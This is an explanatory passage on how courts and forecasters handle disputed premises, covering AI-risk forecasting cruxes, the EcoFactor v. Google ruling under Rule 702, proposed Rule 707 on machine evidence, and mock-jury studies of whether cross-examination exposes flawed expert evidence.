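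Participants often disagreed about what an outcome would imply for the risk of catastrophe. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, so the answer would be a good test of their economic forecasts. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The concerned group itself was split six to five. Some participants saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

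Participants' views of what an event would mean could also change within weeks. One question concerned two disasters caused by AI, the second larger than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk after such disasters was 37% when they had ten minutes to think, but 17% when they had about an hour. The later estimate was lower than their estimate without any disasters, possibly because a disaster might frighten governments into acting. If an hour's thought can reverse the direction of the effect, the ten-minute forecasts are an unreliable basis for ranking cruxes.

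Putting a single number on this kind of uncertainty can also hide how little you know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die on which one side has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. A sceptic who says 0.1% and a concerned participant who says 25% may differ partly because they handle the same ignorance differently.

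The results come from only 22 people, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed. The researchers tested how much their rankings of the questions depended on who took part, and found that the order of many questions was mostly due to chance. The replication question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, but it would make no difference for many other pairs.

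The selection probably also made persuasion look harder than it is. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament that rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments, and anyone those arguments had convinced would not have qualified as a sceptic in 2023. People hearing the arguments for the first time might change their minds more.

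## EcoFactor v. Google and Rule 702: how courts screen an expert's premises

The forecasters could finish their project without agreeing about AI, but a trial has to end with a verdict. American courts have rules about which premises an expert may put before a jury, who has to prove them, and who loses if nobody can. In May 2025, the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, applied these rules to a dispute about thermostats in *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC*. The judges disagreed about how much an expert may take for granted. Chief Judge Moore wrote for eight of the ten judges, and Judges Reyna and Stark each wrote a partial dissent.

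EcoFactor owns a patent on running smart thermostats over a network. A jury found that Google's Nest thermostats infringed it and awarded EcoFactor $20,019,300. EcoFactor's damages expert, David Kennedy, had estimated what Google owed by imagining the licence the two companies would have negotiated just before the infringement began. He concluded that Google would have agreed to pay a certain royalty on each thermostat (the published opinion gives the rate only as "$X"). One of his main reasons was that three other companies had, in his view, already agreed to that rate.

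### What the licences contained

The three companies had each paid EcoFactor a lump sum to settle a lawsuit. $X appears in their licences only in an opening clause about EcoFactor's own beliefs.

| Company | Opening clause | Payment clause |
|---|---|---|
| Daikin | EcoFactor believes $X per unit is a reasonable royalty | The sum "is not based upon sales and does not reflect or constitute a royalty" |
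| Schneider | The same, but Schneider does not agree that $X is reasonable | The same |
| Johnson Controls | EcoFactor believes $X per unit is a reasonable royalty | No such denial |

Kennedy also relied on testimony from EcoFactor's chief executive, Shayan Habib, who said that each lump sum came from multiplying $X by the licensee's past and projected sales. But Habib said that nobody at EcoFactor had seen those sales figures, and Kennedy hadn't seen them either.

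Without sales figures, nobody can tell what rate a lump sum reflects. A payment of $3 million could be $3 on each of a million thermostats or $1 on each of three million. It could also be a round number that both sides accepted to end a lawsuit.

Google asked the trial judge to exclude Kennedy's testimony. The judge refused, explaining only that Google's lawyers could cross-examine Kennedy. They did, and Kennedy confirmed that Habib was his only source for how EcoFactor had arrived at $X.

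Moore and colleagues ruled that the judge should have excluded the testimony, and ordered a new trial on damages. They held that the licences unambiguously stated only EcoFactor's own belief, which none of the three companies had agreed with. Kennedy could have used the licences to show what EcoFactor wanted, but not what the other companies had accepted. They dismissed Habib's account as an unsupported assertion by someone with an interest in the outcome.

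Another problem was that the Johnson licence settled a lawsuit about other EcoFactor patents. Kennedy had testified that nearly all the value of such a settlement lies in the patents at issue in the lawsuit, so by his method Johnson had paid little or nothing for the patent that Google infringed.

### What an expert has to show

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side that calls an expert must show the judge that the testimony probably meets four conditions.

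| Condition | In Kennedy's testimony |
|---|---|
| (a) The expert's knowledge will help the jury | Putting a price on a patent takes specialist knowledge |
| (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | Three companies had agreed to pay $X |
| (c) It comes from reliable principles and methods | Damages should match the licence that a willing owner and a willing user would have negotiated |
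| (d) The opinion reliably applies those methods to the facts | Google would therefore have agreed to $X too |

Condition (b) concerns the expert's premises about the case, and condition (d) concerns the inference from them. Condition (c) is partly about premises too, because a method rests on general claims about the world. The majority called Kennedy's method sound, but his testimony failed on condition (b).

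Condition (b) requires the judge to find only that the expert has enough support for the premise, not that the premise is true. That is easier to satisfy than the rule in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where the solver had to prove any advanced theorem it relied on.

Whether a claim is a premise also depends on where the argument starts. "Three companies agreed to $X" is a premise of Kennedy's opinion about Google, but he concluded it from the licences. The judges might have had to take that premise on trust. By going back to the licences, they replaced it with a premise about the meaning of a few sentences, which they could read for themselves.

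### Why cross-examination isn't enough

The Supreme Court told trial judges to check that scientific testimony is relevant and has a reliable basis in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. But the Court didn't want judges to exclude every expert with a weak point. It described cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof as the traditional ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence".

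The judge therefore decides whether the expert has good grounds for the opinion before the jury hears the expert and decides how much to believe. The judge can answer an objection by telling the other side to cross-examine only if the objection is about how much to believe the expert. Researchers have used mock juries to test whether jurors make good use of what cross-examination brings out.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court dealt with a faulty inference. An electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs, and his experts cited studies in which infant mice developed tumours after massive doses. A judge could accept every result in those studies and still doubt that they were strong evidence about an adult man with far less exposure. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and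 the opinion proffered". Judges don't have to admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's word. Moore and colleagues relied on that point because Kennedy had treated EcoFactor's belief as an agreement between two companies.

The committee that drafts the evidence rules added conditions (b), (c) and (d) in 2000, after *Daubert*. Many courts still treated an expert's factual basis as a question of weight (how much the jury should believe the testimony) rather than admissibility (whether the jury should hear it). Under that reading, condition (b) would exclude almost nothing, because an expert could assert a premise with little support and leave the other side to rebut it in front of the jury. In 2023, the committee called these rulings an incorrect application of the rule and added the burden of proof to its text.

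Part of the confusion came from another rule, Rule 104, which covers preliminary questions about evidence. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that Rule 104 contains two standards. For most questions of admissibility, the judge must personally find that a fact is more likely than not. For some questions of relevance, it is enough that a jury could reasonably find the fact. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that an expert's data are sufficient, but that a reasonable jury could find them sufficient. The judge would exclude the testimony under the first standard, which Rule 702 uses, but admit it under the second. The committee has proposed writing the first standard into Rule 104 as well.

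### What the dissents would have left to the jury

Stark accepted that a judge should exclude an expert's opinion that unquestionably contradicts the evidence it relies on. He would have joined the majority if he had read the evidence as they did. The judges disagreed mostly about the premise itself, and the ten of them couldn't settle it even though they had the same documents.

Stark thought that under the Schneider licence, Schneider might have agreed to use $X in calculating the payment even though it had refused to agree that $X was reasonable. The majority replied that the payment clause rules this out, because the sum "is not based upon sales". Stark thought a jury could weigh the two clauses, and that the jurors who had watched Habib testify should decide whether to believe him. He cited the committee's notes, under which a judge may not exclude an expert just because the judge prefers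 the other side's version of disputed facts.

Reyna also pointed to EcoFactor's figures for the companies' market shares, which Google hadn't disputed. A jury could have used them to estimate sales and check whether the lump sums fitted $X. Reyna also pointed to an email exchange during the Johnson negotiations, in which EcoFactor confirmed that its rates applied to every licensee and Johnson wrote, "We are applying the rates to the time period" in question.

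The majority would not count the email, because Kennedy hadn't relied on it. Under condition (b), the judge considers only the evidence the expert relied on, not the whole record. A premise can therefore be true and supported by decent evidence, but still be inadmissible from an expert who didn't use that evidence.

The judges also disagreed about whether the mistake mattered. Habib had told the jury, without objection, that all three companies agreed to $X, and the award seems to reflect a much lower rate. Reyna concluded that Kennedy's testimony had done no harm, but the majority couldn't rule out that it had influenced the jury.

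The majority has the stronger argument on Daikin and Schneider, since the payment clauses in their licences directly contradict Kennedy. Its argument is weaker on Johnson, whose licence has no such clause. The way the court reached its reading is also somewhat awkward, because neither side had argued that the appeal depended on interpreting the contracts. The judges therefore decided the central premise without hearing the two sides debate it.

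A new jury may never hear about $X. The patent office's appeal board invalidated the patent's remaining claim in January 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, EcoFactor Patent Retrial Over Nest Damages Postponed* (2025), the trial judge paused the retrial that August while EcoFactor considered an appeal.

### Three kinds of premise, three results

Later decisions show that the Federal Circuit has not settled how far judges should go in screening an expert's premises. Crouch (2025), in *Federal Circuit Extends EcoFactor Framework to Patent Damages Apportionment in Jiaxing Decision*, describes the first significant use of *EcoFactor*, in July 2025, when the court set aside a $14 million award and told the trial judge to reassess how a damages expert had divided the value of licences covering many patents.

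In January 2026, by contrast, an appeals panel ruled two to one that a trial judge should not have excluded an expert's survey. Mark Barry, a surgeon, claimed that DePuy, a maker of surgical tools, had encouraged other surgeons to infringe his patents on straightening the spine. His survey expert sent about 4,000 invitations and got 164 completed replies, which a damages expert used to estimate that there had been at least 610,000 infringing operations. The trial judge first admitted the survey but excluded it during the trial, largely because he doubted that the 164 surgeons were representative.

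Stark and Prost (2026) disagreed on appeal in *Barry v. DePuy Synthes Companies*. Stark, writing for the majority, said the trial judge had cited no evidence that these flaws would trouble a survey specialist, so the judge could only speculate that they made the results unreliable. Prost answered that the survey expert had admitted he had only his own word to show that the sample was representative. She also objected that the 2023 amendment was meant to end the habit of treating every flaw as a question for the jury.

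A second expert in the same case had to apply the trial judge's definition of "handle means" as a part "designed especially to be grasped by the hand". Under cross-examination, he agreed that the term covered parts that people had to grasp in order to assemble them. Prost thought this contradicted the definition, because during assembly people grasp many parts that aren't handles. Stark thought the expert had only applied the definition in a debatable way. As in the iceberg debate, questioning revealed that an expert might be stretching a word. The judges then disagreed about whether the trial judge or the jury should act on it.

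Prost and Taranto, the third judge, had both joined the majority in *EcoFactor*, but they disagreed about what it required. The court refused to rehear *Barry* in June 2026, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave DePuy until 14 November to ask for a further appeal (*No. 26A294*, 2026).

A month after *Barry*, Moore wrote for a unanimous Federal Circuit panel in *Willis Electric Co., Ltd. v. Polygroup Ltd* (2026), a patent dispute about artificial Christmas trees with built-in lights. One expert valued the patented connector at $5 a tree and the other at 25 to 35 cents. The jury chose $4, or about $42.5 million in total, and the court upheld the award. Both experts described a negotiation that never happened, so no document could show what price it would have produced, and two competent experts could reach very different answers from the same facts. Crouch (2026) contrasts this with *EcoFactor*,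 where the expert's factual premise was inaccurate.

The type of premise explains much of this pattern. Kennedy's premise concerned contracts in the record, which judges are good at reading. Whether a survey is reliable is a technical question, and a judge may know little more about it than a juror. The price of a hypothetical licence is an estimate with no record to check it against. Screening improves verdicts only if the judge is better than the jury at spotting an unsupported premise, which is most likely when the premise depends on reading a contract.

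The Supreme Court turned down EcoFactor's appeal in October 2025. One question in the appeal, according to Patently-O's *EcoFactor* (2025), was whether the judges had violated the constitutional right to a jury by weighing the evidence themselves. In May 2026, the Court turned down another appeal, whose backers included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. According to the Chamber's *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp*, two federal appeals courts still leave every challenge to an expert's factual basis to the jury, while five require the judge to rule first. That is one side's description of the law, but *Barry* shows that judges can disagree about it even within one court.

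### Other ways to deal with a premise

Excluding an expert is a drastic remedy, and courts have several gentler ones.

The simplest method is a stipulation, in which both sides agree to treat a fact as settled. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), prosecutors charged a man with having a gun despite an earlier serious conviction. He offered to concede the conviction so that the jury wouldn't hear that it was for a violent assault. The prosecutors refused, and the Supreme Court ruled that the trial judge shouldn't have let them. A stipulation also deals with a problem Irving and colleagues raised, in which both debaters accept a premise but the debate's judge doubts it, because in court the jury is told to treat the fact as proved.

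If the parties dispute a premise, an expert can answer a hypothetical question. Kennedy could have said that if the jury found that three companies had paid $X, Google would probably have paid it too. The jury would have decided whether the premise was true, and he would have supplied only the inference. The majority noted that he hadn't done this. He had vouched for the premise himself, as a licensing expert. Even in a hypothetical, an assumed fact needs some support in the evidence.

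Rule 201 lets a judge take judicial notice of a fact, accepting it without evidence, if people in the area generally know it or anyone can verify it from a source "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". A judge could take notice of Wuhan's population from a census, but that would not have settled which region the Rootclaim judges should compare it with. A jury must accept a noticed fact in a civil trial but may reject it in a criminal one.

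Rule 706 allows the judge to appoint a neutral expert to address premises of expert fact, and both sides may cross-examine that expert. In 1996, the judge overseeing thousands of claims about silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the research. They reported in 1998 that the research did not show that implants caused the immune diseases at issue. A court-appointed expert works for neither side but can still be wrong, and jurors may defer to the expert too much.

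English courts can order the two sides' experts to meet before trial and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they don't, and why. English courts have also adopted concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing", which Australian courts developed. The experts give evidence together in a discussion led by the judge, and can question each other.

In the thermostat case, a joint statement might have recorded that both experts accepted the method of imagining a negotiation, that neither had seen the three companies' sales, and that they disagreed about whether the companies had agreed to $X. The judge would have known before the trial which premise to examine. In England, the experts' agreement doesn't bind the parties unless they accept it. This is a sensible precaution because experts can agree on a wrong answer, as the AI consultants tested by Jiang and colleagues often did.

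### When nobody can prove the premise

None of these tools guarantees an answer, so courts use the burden of proof to decide who loses when there isn't one. EcoFactor had to show that Kennedy had a sufficient basis, and it failed. The ruling doesn't establish that Daikin, Schneider and Johnson never used $X to calculate their payments, and their sales figures might have shown that they did.

In most civil cases, the side with the burden of proof has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Suppose 100 people bring similar claims, and the evidence gives each claim a 45% chance of being true. All 100 lose, and about 45 of the verdicts are wrong. No other way of deciding would make fewer mistakes on the same evidence, but it would be a mistake to treat the 100 verdicts as findings that the claims were false.

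The standard of proof also reflects a value premise about which mistakes are worse. If the side with the burden must reach a probability of *t* to win, the law in effect treats a wrongful win for that side as *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a wrongful loss. The two mistakes count equally at 50%, but a wrongful win counts as three times as bad at 75% and 19 times as bad at 95%. Courts don't usually put numbers on the higher standards, but they do vary them. A challenger needs clear and convincing evidence to invalidate a patent in court but only has to show that invalidity is more likely than not at the patent office, so the same evidence can be enough at the patent office and not in court.

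A burden can also shift from one side to the other. Furman describes a draft rule on deepfakes that the committee is keeping in reserve because few judges have had to deal with deepfakes. A party that calls a video fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated it. The side relying on the video would then have to show that it is probably genuine. Without the first step, anyone could make an opponent pay to prove every recording authentic just by raising a doubt.

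With a burden of proof, the two groups of forecasters would have known who had lost the argument, but not how probable a catastrophe was.

### Facts about people in general

Everything so far concerns what American lawyers call adjudicative facts, which are facts about the parties and what happened to them. Courts also rely on legislative facts, which are general claims about the world that help judges decide what the law should be. Rule 201 covers only adjudicative facts, so a judge can adopt a legislative fact even if people reasonably dispute it.

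In *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court kept a rule that let a defendant stop his wife from testifying against him, reasoning that such testimony would be likely to destroy almost any marriage. In *Trammel v. United States* (1980), it instead left the choice to the spouse who would testify, reasoning that if a wife is willing to testify against her husband, there is probably little left of the marriage to protect. Both reasons are empirical claims about married couples, and neither came from a witness whom a lawyer could cross-examine.

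Courts test such facts less rigorously, although more depends on them. A mistake about marriage can affect every later case under the same rule, not just two parties, as a mistake about three licences affects EcoFactor and Google. Judges often get these claims from written briefs, including those of outside groups with an interest in the result. Outside groups filed 21 briefs in the thermostat appeal. These briefs don't have to satisfy Rule 702, and nobody has a clear burden of proving what they assert. The other side can answer in a brief of its own, so there is some debate, but neither side can question the other's sources directly.

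### Evidence from machines

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, which leaves a gap when the opinion comes from a machine. If an expert compared faces, the judge would check the expert's data and methods. But a police officer might run a facial recognition program and report the match it displays without knowing how the program works.

The rules committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. The original text, given in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the four conditions of Rule 702, but would exempt basic scientific instruments. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, however, told the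 committee that prosecutors and others were already using AI evidence without experts.

In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It revised the draft and planned to present it to technology specialists at its autumn meeting. The new version would ordinarily require the side offering AI output to provide an expert to explain how the system produced it. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. A revised rule would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

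Part of the committee's concern is that nobody can cross-examine an AI process, though this is truer of some systems than others. A lawyer could in principle question an earlier copy of a language model, as Barnes and Christiano proposed for AI debaters. The draft note to Rule 707 similarly allows the other side to try to discredit a system by showing that it gave inconsistent results. But a facial recognition program that returns only a match can't explain what it relied on. Even with a system that answers in words, the lawyer would need access to the version that produced the evidence, which its owner may not want to provide.

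## Mock-jury experiments: does cross-examination expose an expert's weak premise?

The Supreme Court assumed in *Daubert* that cross-examination could show jurors what is wrong with an expert's doubtful evidence. Psychologists have tested this assumption for more than 30 years on mock juries, volunteers who read, hear or watch an invented trial and then give verdicts. Researchers can write several versions of the trial that differ only in whether the expert's study is flawed and what the lawyer asks.

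Jurors may trust an expert less after cross-examination because they understood the flaw in the evidence, or because they distrust anyone a lawyer attacks. Researchers call the first response sensitivity, meaning that jurors discount bad evidence more than good, and the second scepticism, meaning that they discount both. A drop in trust is therefore not enough to show that jurors understood the flaw.

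| | Believe a sound study | Believe a flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| No difficult questions | 70% | 70% |
| Questions make jurors sensitive | 68% | 35% |
| Questions make jurors sceptical | 45% | 45% |

An experiment that tests only a flawed study can't show whether cross-examination helps jurors spot the flaw or makes them doubt any expert, because belief would fall either way. A proper test needs at least four groups, so that jurors hear a sound study and a flawed one, each with and without cross-examination. Several of the best-known experiments lack one of these groups.

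### Rats with nothing to compare them with

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, played 192 students a recording of a trial in which a worker blamed his colon cancer on PCBs, the chemicals in the *Joiner* case. Nobody disputed that his employer had exposed him to them. His expert described a study that linked PCBs to cancer in rats, and the company's expert described one that found no link. One of the two studies had no control group (rats that received no PCBs), gave the rats PCBs in an unrealistic way, and had not gone through peer review. The worker's expert presented this flawed study to half of the students, and the company's expert presented it to the other half.

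Lawyers asked both experts about their qualifications, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. For half the juries, a lawyer also asked the weaker expert about the flaws in his study.

A juror has to see why the control group matters to use the expert's answer about it. Suppose 30 of 100 rats given PCBs developed tumours, and the expert concludes that PCBs cause cancer. Some rats develop tumours without PCBs. If 30 of 100 untreated rats would have done so, the PCBs had no effect, and if only five would have, the PCBs probably caused most of the tumours. A study without untreated rats can't distinguish between these possibilities. The count of 30 may be accurate, but the inference is faulty, and a juror can recognize that without knowing any toxicology. However, the expert never contradicts himself, so his answers don't contain the kind of inconsistency that Barnes and Christiano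 wanted to catch by questioning AI copies.

The students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after deliberating in juries of six.

| Questions to the weaker expert | When | Stronger expert | Weaker expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only credentials, fees and past testimony | Before deliberation | 4.64 | 4.88 |
| | After | 4.76 | 4.36 |
| Flaws in his study as well | Before deliberation | 4.52 | 4.45 |
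| | After | 5.07 | 3.52 |

Immediately after hearing about the flaws, the students still rated the two experts about equally. The large gap appeared only after they had talked with each other, perhaps because those who understood the point explained it to the rest. The stronger expert's rating rose, which general scepticism about experts wouldn't explain. But he was never questioned about his own methods, so the experiment doesn't show how well a sound study would hold up under the same questioning.

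Verdicts moved less than the ratings. Salerno and colleagues combined each student's verdict and confidence on a scale from 1 to 22, where 22 meant complete confidence in the verdict that the better study supported. After deliberation, the simple average was 17.5 with the questions about flaws and 16.5 without them. In their statistical model, the questions had a larger effect, of about four points.

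Of the 32 juries, 13 unanimously reached the verdict that the better study supported. About a fifth couldn't agree within half an hour, so about 13 must have unanimously reached the verdict that the worse study supported.

The jurors who were right also seem to have needed some bad arguments to persuade the others. The two experts had similar credentials and fees, so those facts gave no reason to prefer either. Yet juries that spent more of their discussion on such things were more likely to reach the better verdict. This overall link only just reached statistical significance. It appeared among juries that had heard about the flaws, when the remarks came from jurors who already favoured the stronger expert. Salerno and colleagues suggest that these remarks won over jurors who couldn't follow the scientific point or didn't care about it.

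### Questions that discredit and questions that teach

A lawyer can damage an expert's credibility without finding any flaw. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) describes an experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders (1990) in which students read an account of a rape trial. In some versions, the lawyer attacked the psychological expert's credibility with a question whose premise had no support. The students then trusted the expert less, even if the expert denied the suggestion or the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection.

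Other questions try to teach the jury a principle and show how it applies to the expert's study. Austin and Kovera (2015) tested such questions on students who heard an expert discuss eyewitness identification. The expert's study either had a control group or lacked one. When the lawyer attacked only the expert's credentials, the students rated both versions highly. When the lawyer asked at length about the methods, the students showed sensitivity, rating the sound study above the flawed one, but their verdicts didn't change.

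A missing control group may also be unusually easy to spot. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010) reports an experiment with 223 members of the public in which it was the only one of three design flaws that lowered ratings when jurors had no help. The students tested by Austin and Kovera may also have learned about control groups in psychology classes.

In *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) tested whether cross-examination could alert mock jurors to a subtler flaw. They staged a trial about sexual harassment at work and varied the construct validity of the expert's experiment, meaning how well it measured what it was supposed to measure. Construct validity made no difference to how valid the jurors thought the research was, and cross-examination didn't make them more sensitive to it. They were influenced instead by whether other scientists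 generally accepted the research and whether its conditions resembled real life.

Relying on such cues can be reasonable. Acceptance by other scientists is one of the factors judges can consider under *Daubert* when assessing reliability, and a juror who can't check a premise of expert fact may do well to ask what specialists think of it. But the jurors who relied on these cues were judging the research by its reputation, and a flawed study can also have a good reputation.

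### An IQ score of 74

Austin ran a more realistic test, in which 232 adults eligible for jury service watched a filmed trial of about 75 minutes. The trial was based on a real case in which a man sued a school board for putting him in remedial classes. A psychologist had measured his IQ at 74 when he was in kindergarten, and the law allowed the placement at 75 or below. When he was about 18, another test suggested that his intelligence was average.

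The psychologist's evidence came in three versions. In one, the test was sound. In another, she had tested only children the school already thought might need remedial classes, so her expectations could have affected the score. In the third, the test was less consistent, with a reliability of 0.70 to 0.76 instead of 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Some jurors heard a lawyer attack the psychologist's fee and honesty and ask whether anyone can measure intelligence. Others also heard the lawyer or the judge ask questions that explained the psychologist's expectations and the test's reliability, and applied both ideas to her evidence.

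| Version of the test | Average rating of its scientific quality (1 to 7) | Average estimate that the board was negligent |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.52 | 53% |
| Psychologist may have expected a low score | 4.20 | 63% |
| Lower reliability | 4.64 | 52% |

Jurors rated the least consistent test highest, though not significantly higher than the sound one. They were somewhat harder on the board when the psychologist may have expected a low score, but this difference fell just short of significance. The teaching questions had no effect on ratings, estimates or verdicts, whoever asked them.

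About 80% of the jurors correctly remembered whether the psychologist had known what to expect, and 77% picked the right range of reliability scores. So the jurors had been listening, but most seem not to have understood what these facts implied.

A juror would have needed to work out from the test's reliability how far off the boy's score might be. IQ scores usually have a standard deviation of 15 points, so for a test with reliability *r*, the typical error in one person's score is 15 × √(1 − *r*). That is about eight points at *r* = 0.73 and four at *r* = 0.93. The boy would have stayed out of remedial classes with a score of 76, only two points higher, so even the more reliable test was too imprecise to show which side of the limit he belonged on. A lawyer could have helped jurors apply the statistic to the case by asking, "If you had tested him again the next day, might he have scored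 76?" Instead, the expert in the trial described the lower reliability as average, which gave jurors little reason to reject the test.

The unchanged verdicts are weaker evidence against cross-examination than they appear. About 40 people watched a version with no expert, and their verdicts didn't differ significantly from everyone else's. If the expert had little influence on the verdicts, exposing her mistakes couldn't change them much. A juror might also find the board negligent for leaving a boy in remedial classes until he was 17, even if the kindergarten test was perfect.

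In a companion experiment, Austin asked 95 lawyers to write questions for the psychologist. Only 34% of those who read about her possible expectations asked about them. Lawyers who read about low reliability asked about it no more than the others did, and one who read reliability scores of 0.64 to 0.73 wrote of "nearly a 30 percent error rate", which isn't what reliability means. The scripted lawyers in these experiments are therefore probably better at finding flaws than many real lawyers.

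In 2019, Austin, by then publishing as Jacqueline Austin Chorn, and Margaret Kovera added 111 judges to the study. The quality of the test also made no difference to whether the judges would admit it, according to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* The same article reports that mock jurors are less critical of a study when they hear it at trial than when they read it elsewhere, possibly because they assume that evidence in court is valid. A judge who admits a weak study and relies on cross-examination to expose its flaws may therefore unintentionally lead jurors to trust it more.

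### Calling a second expert

Another traditional safeguard is an opposing expert, who can explain a flaw at length without waiting for a lawyer's questions. Levett and Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors one of several versions of a child sexual abuse trial transcript. Depending on the version, the defence expert's study was sound, lacked a control group, or had a confound, meaning that something other than the cause under study could explain the result. The prosecution called either no expert, an expert who ignored the study's methods, or one who criticised them.

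Austin reports that an opposing expert moved verdicts towards the prosecution whether or not the defence study was flawed, and whether or not the opposing expert discussed its methods. Jurors became more sceptical of the defence evidence but showed no sign of being more sensitive to its flaws. Levett and Kovera (2009) got a slightly better result in a sexual harassment trial, where criticism of a missing control group led jurors to rate the flawed study below the sound one, but their verdicts didn't reflect that difference.

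An opposing expert can even undo good teaching by the first expert. In an experiment by Cutler and Penrod (1995), also described by Austin, jurors who heard one expert explain what makes eyewitnesses reliable paid more attention to whether the witness had seen the crime under good conditions. When a second expert pointed out the limits of the research behind this testimony, jurors paid less attention to those conditions and distrusted the eyewitness in general.

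One exception comes from Jones and Kovera (2015). In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera reports that an opposing expert did help when the expert used a visual demonstration that took jurors through the flaws one at a time and showed how each undermined the other expert's conclusion. The jurors in the IQ trial apparently couldn't make that connection by themselves. Kovera ran or supervised most of the experiments on scientific evidence described here, so a weakness in her group's methods could affect many of the results.

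### Bite marks, hairs and bullets

Cross-examination has had clearer effects on forensic experts. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence*, gave jurors recruited at a county courthouse a hypothetical case in which the key prosecution witness was a dentist who compared bite marks. Jurors trusted him less and convicted less often when he admitted that his interpretation was subjective, or that he had seen case information that he didn't need and that could have biased him. An expert whose laboratory kept such information from him was largely protected from this attack, so hard questions alone don't explain the effect.

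The psychologist in the IQ trial had much the same flaw, since she might have expected a particular answer before she began. But she was one of several witnesses in a civil trial, while the prosecution in the bite-mark case depended heavily on the dentist and had to meet a higher standard of proof. The lawyers in the bite-mark case also argued about bias, and didn't just ask about it. Any of these differences could explain why only the jurors in that case changed their verdicts.

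Eastwood and Caldwell (2015), in *Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence*, gave 155 mock jurors a sexual assault trial in which an expert overstated what a comparison of hairs could prove. The hairs may well have looked alike, so the fault was again in the inference. More jurors voted not guilty when a defence expert explained the limits of the method, but instructions from the judge had no effect. Since the prosecution's testimony was invalid in every version of the trial, the result can't show whether the defence expert would have swayed as many jurors against a careful hair examiner.

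A more recent study, *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence* (Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper, 2025), looked at testimony from firearms examiners, who compare the marks on bullets to decide whether they came from the same gun. Jurors became less certain when a lawyer questioned the examiner about scientific criticism of the field. Their certainty didn't recover when the other lawyer pointed out that courts routinely admit such evidence. The jurors were right not to be reassured, because routine admission is little evidence of accuracy. The experiment varied how certain the examiner sounded and what the lawyers asked, but not the quality of the comparison, so it too can't show whether cross-examination made jurors more sensitive to weak evidence or just more sceptical in general.

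### Why the results conflict

The experiments only partly fit the idea that jurors can spot bad reasoning but not bad data. That pattern would make sense, since jurors can check an inference without specialist knowledge.

| Flaw | Where the fault lies | Did questions or a rebuttal help? |
|---|---|---|
| No control group | Inference | Yes for ratings, rarely for verdicts |
| Confound | Inference | No |
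| Poor match between the measurement and the claim | Inference | No |
| Examiner may have expected the answer | Data | No for the IQ test, yes for the bite mark |
| Inconsistent test | Data | No |

Jurors' familiarity with the flaw seems to matter more. Many people have heard of control groups, and most can understand that a dentist might see what he expects to see. Construct validity takes longer to explain, and a juror who understands it still has to decide how much the expert's conclusion depends on it.

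The design of the experiments also matters. Several measured individual opinions without deliberation, but in the PCB trial the gap between the experts appeared only after jurors had deliberated. An earlier study by Salerno and McCauley (2009), summarised in the Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors’ judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021), had only 55 students. Its lawyers attacked the good expert's credibility and the bad expert's methods, so the study cannot show whether questions about methods would have hurt the good expert as much. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making*, a systematic review, discusses a study in which cross-examination reversed the effect of expert testimony. Critics objected that the questioning went further than a real court would allow and that the jurors didn't deliberate.

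### Verdicts with no answer key

Researchers can decide in advance which study is better, and Salerno and colleagues counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the better study. This doesn't establish that the verdict was true, because a badly designed study can still reach the right conclusion. Real trials are harder to judge because both experts' work usually has flaws and nobody has established beforehand whose is worse.

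It is also unclear how much the quality of expert testimony should change a verdict. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse involving recantation* reports that mock jurors could tell weak expert testimony from strong, but that their verdicts didn't consistently reflect the difference. Jurors probably do sometimes fail to use what they notice, but a juror who weighs the testimony correctly can also reach the same verdict whether it is weak or strong. Suppose the other evidence in a civil case makes the plaintiff's claim 90% likely to be true. A sound study whose result is four times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises that probability to 97%, while a worthless study leaves it at 90%, so the juror should find for the plaintiff either way. If the other evidence is evenly balanced, the same two studies lead to 80% and 50%, and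 the verdict should depend on which one the juror heard.

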